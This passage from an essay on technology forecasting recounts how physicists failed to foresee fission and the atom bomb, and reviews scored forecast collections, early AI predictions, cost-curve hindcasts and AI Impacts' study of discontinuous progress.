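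Doubts also remain about how much Szilard had worked out. In the patent's main example, carbon absorbs a double neutron and releases a single one, then beryllium absorbs the single neutron and releases a double one. Nobody had shown that double neutrons existed. Even if they did, each reaction would lead to only one more, so the chain would not grow. Szilard also considered having beryllium turn one neutron into two, which would make a growing chain, but that reaction uses up energy. An early version of the application named uranium and thorium as candidates because they emit alpha particles, which is not the property that lets uranium sustain a chain reaction. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

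By 1934 Szilard had a conditional forecast that a chain reaction would be possible if a suitable element existed. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said much the same that year when someone asked him whether nuclear energy was science fiction. If anyone found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, he said, "one is all set". Neither man had good evidence that such a reaction existed. There were only about ninety elements to test, but Szilard had no guarantee that any of them would work, and British physicists showed no enthusiasm for testing them.

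Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had meanwhile begun bombarding one element after another with neutrons. When they bombarded uranium, they split its nuclei without knowing it. They took the products for new elements heavier than uranium, and researchers in Berlin and Paris spent years studying these supposed elements. Fission was therefore happening in laboratories more than four years before anyone recognised it. An outsider counting experiments or papers would have seen that the field was active, but not that researchers were misinterpreting their results.

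Experts were growing more doubtful about atomic power at this time. Einstein told reporters in Pittsburgh in December 1934 that attempts to release it were fruitless. In January 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He was probably describing the trend in knowledge accurately, since each new result had made the known methods look worse, but the discovery of fission made that trend irrelevant less than three years later.

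Even Szilard gave up in the last days of 1938, when he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because indium, another element he had hoped could sustain a chain reaction, could not. In January 1939 the US National Resources Committee published a report on energy policy in which an official at the National Bureau of Standards classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically". By then chemists in Berlin had split uranium and knew their result was strange.

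### The missing number

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had been studying what they believed was radium, produced by firing neutrons at uranium. In December 1938 they found that the substance was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. They wrote that this result went against all previous experience in nuclear physics, and acknowledged that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

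Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped from Germany to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out that a uranium nucleus could behave like a drop of liquid. An extra neutron makes it wobble and stretch, and once it has a narrow waist, the electric repulsion between its two ends pushes them apart. They calculated the energy released from the repulsion and then from the small loss of mass, and got about 200 million electron volts both times. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

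He had some reason to say so. Physicists already knew enough about nuclear masses to see that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. Chemists had studied branching chain reactions since the 1920s, and Fermi's group had shown that slow neutrons were especially effective at changing nuclei. But in forty years of experiments, nobody had seen a nucleus lose anything larger than an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), except when very light nuclei such as lithium split. So almost nobody considered that a heavy nucleus might break in half. Knowing most of the relevant physics did not help people forecast when someone would discover fission.

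Frisch confirmed fission by experiment on 13 January 1939, and several American laboratories had done so by the end of the month. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first gave a mistaken proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the signals on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

Whether a bomb was possible now depended mainly on how many neutrons each fission released. A physicist who discussed this in Washington at the end of January recalls on Web of Stories that if one neutron led to two, ten steps would give a thousand neutrons and twenty steps a million, but that nobody knew whether the extra neutrons existed. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

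Fermi, by then at Columbia University in New York, made his well-known forecast after Szilard proposed, around 1 February, that physicists keep their results secret from Germany. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked why, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi already knew about fission, and he was estimating the chance that an experiment nobody had yet completed would come out a particular way. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, skips more than five years by going straight from the traffic light in 1933 to this exchange, which gives the impression that Fermi was judging Szilard's original idea.

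We can't easily tell whether ten percent was a bad estimate. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that events a good forecaster gives a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have been well calibrated. To find out, we would need many of his forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. A commenter on the post replied that less than four years before he built a chain reaction, Fermi still thought one was probably impossible. His forecast could have been reasonable and still a poor guide to the outcome, because the decisive fact was not yet available.

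Some physicists argued that if a chain reaction were possible, it would already have happened in nature. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested one to Frisch, Frisch replied that uranium deposits would then no longer exist. Rutherford had made the same argument about the whole planet in 1922. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature has not. The survival of natural ore shows only that uranium does not explode in the concentrations and shapes found in nature.

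Experiments settled the question in March and April 1939, when teams in Paris and New York reported that each fission released between 2 and 3.5 neutrons on average (the correct figure is about 2.5). Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to reconsider secrecy in March. The Paris group's paper appeared in *Nature* on 22 April, and within a week or so it had prompted officials in Germany and Britain to start securing uranium. A forecaster could reasonably have raised the probability of a bomb sharply that spring, whatever number he had given in January, although a curve of explosive power would not have changed.

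### From possible to finished

For most of 1939, physicists thought a bomb was possible in principle but probably a long way off. The chain reaction works best in uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Getting one kilogram of it takes at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium, even with perfect separation. Bohr said in April that it would take "the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". The letter that Szilard drafted and Einstein signed for President Roosevelt in August warned that a bomb could destroy a port, but said it might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to arrive by boat. According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists generally felt that if anyone built such a weapon, it would be the next generation.

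Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, published a paper on critical mass that year because he considered it improbable that anyone could separate enough uranium-235 to make it dangerous. In the spring of 1940 he and Frisch calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms, rather than tons. They also suggested a way to bring the pieces together quickly enough that the bomb would not go off too early. Their memorandum revived the British work, which had been close to ending, and the American project. It changed the expected date of a bomb by years by replacing a guess about a quantity with a calculation, without adding any new principle.

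After that, the uncertainty was increasingly about engineering and money. On 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech, Fermi's team in Chicago started, controlled and stopped a chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*). This made the scientists confident that no law of nature ruled out a bomb. It also made a second route more practical, because reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium. Plutonium can also sustain an explosion, and chemists can separate it by fairly ordinary methods. The American project pursued both routes at once, so a failure in one would not have stopped it. The first test, Trinity, in July 1945, used plutonium.

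By 1943, a forecaster with the project's internal reports could have given a useful estimate of when the bomb would be ready. In 1939, the forecaster would also have needed to predict how much governments would spend. Neither the US Army nor the Navy spent more than seven million dollars a year on research between 1935 and 1939, while the bomb cost two billion. The physicists who expected the next generation to build it may have been right about how long it would take with peacetime budgets, and wrong because they did not foresee how much a government would spend in wartime.

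### Extending the explosives curve

The forecaster in the analogy has none of this information, only the record of explosives. The usual measure is relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of the explosive. It rose from roughly 0.5 for early gunpowder to 2 for the best chemical explosives over about a thousand years, doubling about once every 500 years.

Fat Man, the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT and weighed a little under five tons, which gives it a relative effectiveness of about 4,500. The time needed to reach that figure at the old rate is:

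- Doublings from 2 to 4,500: log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11.1
- Time at 500 years per doubling: 11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600 years

The forecaster would therefore have expected such a weapon around the year 7500. Grace (2015) estimates that the jump equalled about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, based on fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years followed by more than eleven at once. AI Impacts' estimate of about 7,000 years corresponds to one doubling roughly every 630 years.

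These figures vary because the record contains only two doublings, so a small change in the starting value for gunpowder shifts the estimate by a thousand years or more. When AI Impacts left out the early gunpowder data, it still got more than 3,000 years. The shape of the curve matters even more. If relative effectiveness had risen in a straight line, gaining 1.5 every thousand years, it would have taken about three million years to reach 4,500. All of these versions miss 1945 by so much that the choice between them makes no practical difference.

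### The price of an explosion

The bomb looks much less remarkable when the measure is cost. AI Impacts estimated the price of an explosion equal to one ton of TNT, in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| One additional Mark 3 atom bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| First nine atom bombs, including the whole project, 1946 | $111,000 |
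| Planned US nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the first atom bombs were a somewhat more expensive way to produce an explosion than TNT, and far more expensive if the factories and research are included. Large savings came only later. If the 1946 and 2013 figures are comparable, the cost of building a weapon halved about every twelve years.

These data are too weak, however, to rule out a moderate jump in cost. The $16,800 figure relies on an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral, just before take-off, that the bomb cost about $25 million. The 1920 figures cover only the explosive material, while the atom bomb figures cover more of the weapon, so the table probably makes conventional bombs look too cheap. For ammonium nitrate, AI Impacts also used the low end of a price range of 10 to about 15 cents a pound, and the high end would raise its cost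 to nearly $9,000. The 2013 plan may include refurbished weapons as well as new ones. Most importantly, there is no long series of prices from before the bomb, so nobody can calculate how many years of progress it represented.

A forecaster in the 1930s who looked at cost would therefore have been less wrong about the first bombs than one who looked at weight. But weight mattered to an air force because an aircraft can carry only so much. An air force using conventional bombs would have had to deliver about 21,000 tons of TNT to match Fat Man.

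### What the physics gave

Physicists in January 1939 could estimate the size of the jump without any history of explosives. They needed only Meitner and Frisch's figure of 200 million electron volts per fission and some standard constants:

- Atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235: about 2.6 × 10²⁴
- Energy per fission: 200 million electron volts, or about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules
- Energy from splitting every atom: about 8.2 × 10¹³ joules
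- Energy of a thousand tons of TNT: about 4.2 × 10¹² joules
- Result: about 20,000 tons of TNT

A kilogram of uranium-235 thus has about 20 million times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. George Pegram, a dean at Columbia, gave a more cautious estimate in March 1939, when he told the US Navy that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive. Fat Man's explosion released the energy of about one kilogram of completely split material. Its relative effectiveness was only 4,500 because the chart counts the weight of the whole weapon, most of which was casing, conventional explosive and plutonium that did not split. On the old curve, reaching a relative effectiveness of 20 million would have taken about 11,600 years.

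This calculation gives an upper limit on the energy from each kilogram, but it can't be used to predict when a bomb would be built, since it would have been just as valid if nobody had built one until 1990. It doesn't even show that a bomb is possible. If each fission had released fewer than one neutron on average, uranium would still have yielded 200 million electron volts per fission, but it couldn't have sustained a chain reaction.

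## How past technology forecasts have scored

People who cite Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Fermi's "remote possibility" often also cite Wilbur Wright's forecast about his own invention. In 1901, two years before the brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years", by his own account to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908.

Ord and Yudkowsky use these cases to argue that experts are unreliable when they confidently deny that a technology is coming. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird's reply, argues that the cases are weaker evidence than they appear. The only source for Wright's forecast is Wright himself, speaking seven years later. He may have made it up to make the achievement sound more remarkable, or his memory may have exaggerated it. He may also have said it out of frustration, without meaning it literally. Even if he meant it, he said it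 once and in private, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish.

Aird's broader objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky had only four cases, and probably knew of them because the experts had turned out to be wrong. If experts had made 1,000 serious forecasts about technology and only 1 percent had failed, a writer could still pick four examples from the ten failures. Finding four failures therefore does almost nothing to show whether the failure rate is closer to 1 percent or 99 percent.

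Several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that hand-picked cases are still informative if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only a hundred advances as important as flight and the atom bomb, and both took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2 percent of such advances have done so. Aird thought this was a good point, but it doesn't show that such surprises are common. Another reader suspected that a critic could find an excuse for almost any failed forecast, so the flaws in these four may be no worse than those in an average expert prediction. A third pointed out that an expert who says "remote" and means 10 percent misleads listeners about as badly as one who is wrong. That is a fair reply to Aird's defence of Fermi, but listeners can ask what the expert means, as Rabi did.

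Experts have also expected breakthroughs that did not come. Scientists first thought of nuclear fusion as a source of power in the 1920s and created the most widely used reactor design, the tokamak, in the 1950s. Funk (2017) remarks in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* that many scientists and engineers were still optimistic about fusion. The economist John Kay looked back at *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and observed that we do not light cities with artificial moons, control the weather or live in undersea colonies.

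This list would be as one-sided as the other. In a passage that Aird quotes, Luke Muehlhauser, who studied long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, complained that most arguments on the subject are "purely anecdotal". Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting forecasts without regard to how they turned out and scoring them all.

### Collections of scored forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. People with technical expertise did at best slightly better than people without it, and expertise in the particular technology made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were even less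 accurate; someone might foresee the car, for example, but not the growth of suburbs.

Ogburn's 1937 study for President Roosevelt recommended thirteen inventions that already existed in some form, so the planners were mostly predicting how far known inventions would spread. Air conditioning, television and synthetic rubber did spread. But the list could not have included anything that depended on fission, which nobody had yet discovered.

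In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Albright (2002) scored the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast on a scale of 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent were.

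The panel gave its best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many applications. It gave its worst ratings to cheap missile defence, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and human hibernation, which was on the list once for hours or days and once for months or years.

Muehlhauser finds it hard to say whether 45 percent is a good score. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were, so there is nothing to compare it with. A forecaster could have scored 100 percent by predicting only that people would still use bicycles in 2000, but that forecast would have been useless. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had come true.

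Kahn and Wiener were much too confident, however. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that these innovations would arrive by 2000. That statement could be read loosely, but they also listed "less likely" innovations on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have given each of the 100 "very likely" innovations more than an 83 percent chance, yet fewer than half arrived. Untrained people do better on general-knowledge questions, where they are right about 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

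Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, far more than in any other field. He advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies, where falling costs let more people experiment and their experiments lower costs further.

Kay's assessment shows why this advice is hard to follow in advance. Someone in 1966 who extrapolated the recent pace of progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more than happened, while in electronics the same method would have predicted too little. Kay gives a general impression, not a count, but if he is right, forecasters needed to know which trends would last and could not tell this from the curves alone.

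In 2001, and each year from 2003, MIT's *Technology Review* named ten emerging technologies that it expected to have a profound effect on the economy soon. Funk looked up sales, mostly in 2015, for the forty picks from 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. He left out seven because terms such as "mechatronics" were too broad to measure. Of the other 33, four had sales above $10 billion and 21 had sales below $1 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked also passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. Funk thinks the editors overemphasized new science as the source of new products. Their descriptions of each pick featured leading university researchers, whereas smartphones mostly combined existing components.

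Sales are a rough measure of whether a forecast was right. The magazine's biggest success, data mining, passed $100 billion only because Funk counted sales of "big data" instead. Natural language processing had sales of $1 billion to $5 billion, but his data predate today's chatbots by several years, so the same pick would score much better now. Funk also found the eight missed technologies by looking for recent successes in the business press. Almost any list of ten forecasts will appear to miss a lot when compared with everything that succeeded.

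### Which methods did best

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts by nine attributes, including method, field, publication type and time horizon. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones.

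Expert forecasts eventually came true most often, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. For instance, a doctor may be the best person to ask whether a baby will learn to walk, but a chart of when other babies did may give a better estimate of the month.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, examined a larger sample of forecasts for the US Defense Department in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, kept the 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055 of them against later evidence. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. Six of the eight methods reliably beat a theoretical random guess.

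These results support trend extrapolation in general, but they are much weaker evidence that it can predict discoveries. Forecasters can extrapolate only when they have numbers, usually because people are already making and measuring the technology. Experts get the questions without numbers. Quantitative methods may therefore have done better partly because they were used on easier questions. Mullins's team also checked fewer than half of the forecasts it extracted. If successes leave more records than failures, the forecasts it could check were more successful than the rest.

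According to New Space Economy, Fye and colleagues could not build a useful model of accuracy from the forecast attributes they had recorded, so they found no way to tell good forecasts from bad ones in advance. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, as in Albright's data, but Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data.

They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. If this holds generally, no standard adjustment will correct a forecast's date. Someone who hears that AGI is ten years away can't double the figure on the assumption that technologists always exaggerate, or halve it on the assumption that experts are always too cautious. However, the researchers may have compared dates only for events that eventually happened. If so, they left out predictions of things that never happened, such as human hibernation,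 all of which were too early.

### Early predictions of AI

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of early AI predictions to see whether AI researchers have consistently expected too much too soon, as many people believe. He found that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades.

Some early AI forecasts were clearly wrong. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between 1972 and 1989. He expected such a machine to design better machines and set off an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978, and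 in 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human around 1994, give or take ten years. The event he was forecasting changed slightly each time, but between 1962 and 1970 his central date became 16 years later.

Some researchers expected rapid progress because they believed that chess drew on the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour, so a machine that played it well would be most of the way to general intelligence. Extending a curve of chess performance would not have revealed this mistake, because the curve could be accurate about chess without measuring progress towards general intelligence. Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field the most substantial made at the time, and guesses that it would have persuaded him, though he can't be sure.

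Other famous predictions are less clear than people make them sound. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he predicted that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant what we would call AGI.

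In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. People use this quotation to show that AI researchers always promise too much, and Wright's remark to show that experts are too cautious, but it is uncertain whether either man made the forecast attributed to him.

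A survey from 1972 gives a more balanced sample of opinion. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field when computers would show adult human-level intelligence:

| Expected time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The first group was wrong. The largest group ruled out human-level AI before 2022, which was correct by most definitions. This was the most common answer even near the end of the period of greatest enthusiasm, which someone who knew only the famous quotations would not have guessed. But the survey did not record how confident the respondents were, so we can't tell whether the first group was making a firm prediction or a loose guess.

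After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did one commercial job such as configuring orders for computers. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that the field went through repeated waves of predicting human-level AI.

The record also contains fewer independent opinions than the number of forecasts suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual AI predictions in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close circle read and persuade one another, so twenty similar dates from them are much weaker evidence than twenty from strangers.

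### Hindcasts of cost curves

Hindcasts avoid many of these problems because a computer follows a fixed rule, and nobody has to decide what the forecaster meant. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran hindcasts on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, and repeated the test from many starting years in each record.

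They tested six rules. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, a lamp that costs $100 after a factory has made 1,000 will cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. The other rules used the current year's production or combined several of these measures.

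Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If the total number of lamps ever made doubles every three years, a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling is the same as a 20 percent fall every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, tested Wright's law using the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even then, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly.

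Nagy and colleagues tested a rule that combined Wright's and Moore's laws. It fit past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the final comparison. People who choose a curve by how closely it fits past data may therefore choose one that forecasts poorly.

### How wrong an extrapolation should be

A forecaster also needs to know how far off the forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this and tested it on 53 technologies. They used the natural logarithm of cost, because on that scale equal percentage changes are equal steps. They assumed that cost follows a random walk with drift:

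log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

In this model, the drift is the same every year, and the shocks are random and permanent. If a shortage raises a price by 10 percent this year, next year's change starts from the higher price, not from the old trend line.

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the past m years and added it τ times to today's log cost. This forecast can go wrong in two ways:

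- **Future shocks.** If the yearly shocks have standard deviation K, each one has variance K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them have a variance of K²τ.
- **The wrong drift.** The average of m noisy years has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

The total variance of the error in log cost is the sum of these:

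K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a technology's log cost has been falling by 0.10 a year, its yearly noise K is 0.15, and the forecaster has 20 years of data and wants to look 10 years ahead:

- Central forecast: e^(−0.10 × 10) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 of today's cost
- Variance: 0.15² × (10 + 10²/20) = 0.0225 × 15 ≈ 0.34
- Standard deviation: √0.34 ≈ 0.58
- Range of one standard deviation: e^(−1 − 0.58) to e^(−1 + 0.58), or about 0.21 to 0.66 of today's cost

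The real cost should fall inside this range about two times in three. Future shocks contribute two thirds of the variance here, and uncertainty about the drift contributes one third. The two contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that, uncertainty about the drift contributes more. If K is also estimated from the same twenty years of data, the range should be slightly wider.

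Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between neighbouring years. An unusually good year for cost reduction tends to follow another good one, so the shocks cancel out less than they would if the years were independent.

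They allowed for this by using one value for the strength of the correlation across all technologies, which they chose to correct the size of the predicted errors. When they estimated the correlation directly from the cost records, they got a much lower value, and the predicted errors were still too small. The stronger evidence for their method is that one value worked for forecasts at almost every distance from one to twenty years ahead.

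With their correction, the ranges in the example become noticeably wider:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range from the simple formula | Range with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.42 to 0.88 | 0.37 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.66 | 0.17 to 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.04 to 0.49 |

The corrected model gives about a 10 percent chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does today, compared with about 4 percent under the simple formula.

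Technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of decline. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year would typically have a K of about 0.10, while one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year would have a K of about 0.40. Transistors fell at that faster rate, but their K was 0.24. Forecasts for the steepest curves therefore need wider ranges, although a long, steep decline often makes people most confident. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, actual costs also tended to fall slightly less than predicted, though fewer technologies had enough data to check this.

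Experts have sometimes done much worse than this. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They don't suggest replacing experts with curves, but a curve has the advantage that anyone can measure its past errors and use them to set the range of a forecast.

### What hindcasts leave out

Nagy's data include only technologies with at least ten years of production records. The data exclude technologies that failed after three years, as well as those that engineers announced but never managed to build. Judging a new technology's prospects from this sample would therefore understate the risk of failure.

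Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They wanted to study improving technologies, but they used each technology's entire record to choose them. A forecaster partway through that record would not have known which trends would last. The hindcasts therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that kept improving, and real forecasters would probably have made larger errors.

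Nuclear and solar power show how much this can matter. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and a satellite carried the first practical solar cells in 1958. By 2013 solar modules were about 2,330 times cheaper than in 1956, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. Nobody could have predicted this difference by extrapolation in 1958, because neither technology had a cost record to extend. Farmer and Lafond's method needs at least five years of cost data to make a forecast.

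Hindcasts of this kind also do not count the arrival of a rival technology as an error. The new technology's costs go into a new series, and forecasts for the old series may remain accurate. Someone in 1935 who extrapolated the price of TNT to 1945 might have scored well, even though the atom bomb arrived that year.

### Envelope curves

In the 1960s some forecasters tried to include future inventions in the trend by drawing one line through a succession of technologies. A single technology often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. If a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, a line across the tops of the S-curves, called an envelope curve, can keep rising. *The real cost of sequencing* explains the long exponential growth of computing this way, as many S-curves laid over one another.

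Suppose one kind of memory device levels off at 10 pages per gram, a second kind replaces it twenty years later and reaches 100, and a third takes another twenty years to reach 1,000. The envelope of the three curves rises tenfold every twenty years. A forecaster can extend it to predict 10,000 pages per gram in another twenty years without knowing how the fourth device will work. This partly answers the argument that a curve of known methods can't give a date for a goal that needs an unknown one.

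Trend extrapolation works only if new technologies keep arriving at about the old pace and each improves on the last by about the same factor. Computer chips met this condition for decades, partly because the industry used Moore's law to plan its research. Manufacturers treated the curve as a target and spent whatever they needed to stay on it. But Farmer and Lafond cite studies which found that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of about fifty years or less.

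Envelope curves are also much easier to draw in hindsight. Someone looking back at memory devices knows that the second and third kinds arrived, and probably wouldn't have drawn the curve if those kinds hadn't. If Kay is right, forecasters in 1966 who trusted the long rise in transport speeds, where each new kind of vehicle had been faster than the last, would have expected much faster transport than they got.

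An envelope curve can also underestimate progress. The thousand-year curve of explosive power was an envelope, since it ran from gunpowder through the stronger chemical explosives that replaced it. Extrapolating it would still have predicted the atom bomb thousands of years too late.

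## How often technological progress jumps

The atom bomb arrived thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives, but we can't tell from one case how often trends fail that badly. Researchers at AI Impacts spent several years looking for other cases to get a baseline for judging whether AI might advance in a leap. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis.

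### How the researchers measured a jump

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked people on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each suggestion they followed up, they looked for something to measure. A better cotton gin, for example, might increase the cotton cleaned per worker per day, lower the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or reduce injuries. They chose measures largely based on what data they could find, and left out those that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

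They then extended the past trend to the date of each new record, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how early the record had come. In their own example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800:

- Progress since the last record: 800 − 600 = 200
- Time this would take at the old rate: 200 ÷ 2 = 100 years
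- Time that actually passed: 5 years
- Size of the discontinuity: 100 − 5 = 95 years

They subtracted the time that had passed, so progress that only catches up with the earlier trend does not count as a discontinuity. If nobody improves a technology for a century and someone then delivers exactly the progress expected over that century, the discontinuity is zero.

The researchers called a discontinuity "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress. They called it "robust" if one of them judged that the new record clearly departed from an established trend. Many large discontinuities were not robust. Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster on his second voyage than on his first, which counts as a jump of 1,465 years, but AI Impacts attributes this to causes such as the crew's experience and knowledge of where they were going.

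The size of a jump can also depend on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. The SS Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on Royal Navy warships. But those warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. AI Impacts finds that the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Although the curve fitted the past best, it would soon have forecast impossibly large ships.

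### What they found

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. Only 14 of these were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of them:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
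| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atom bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
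| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

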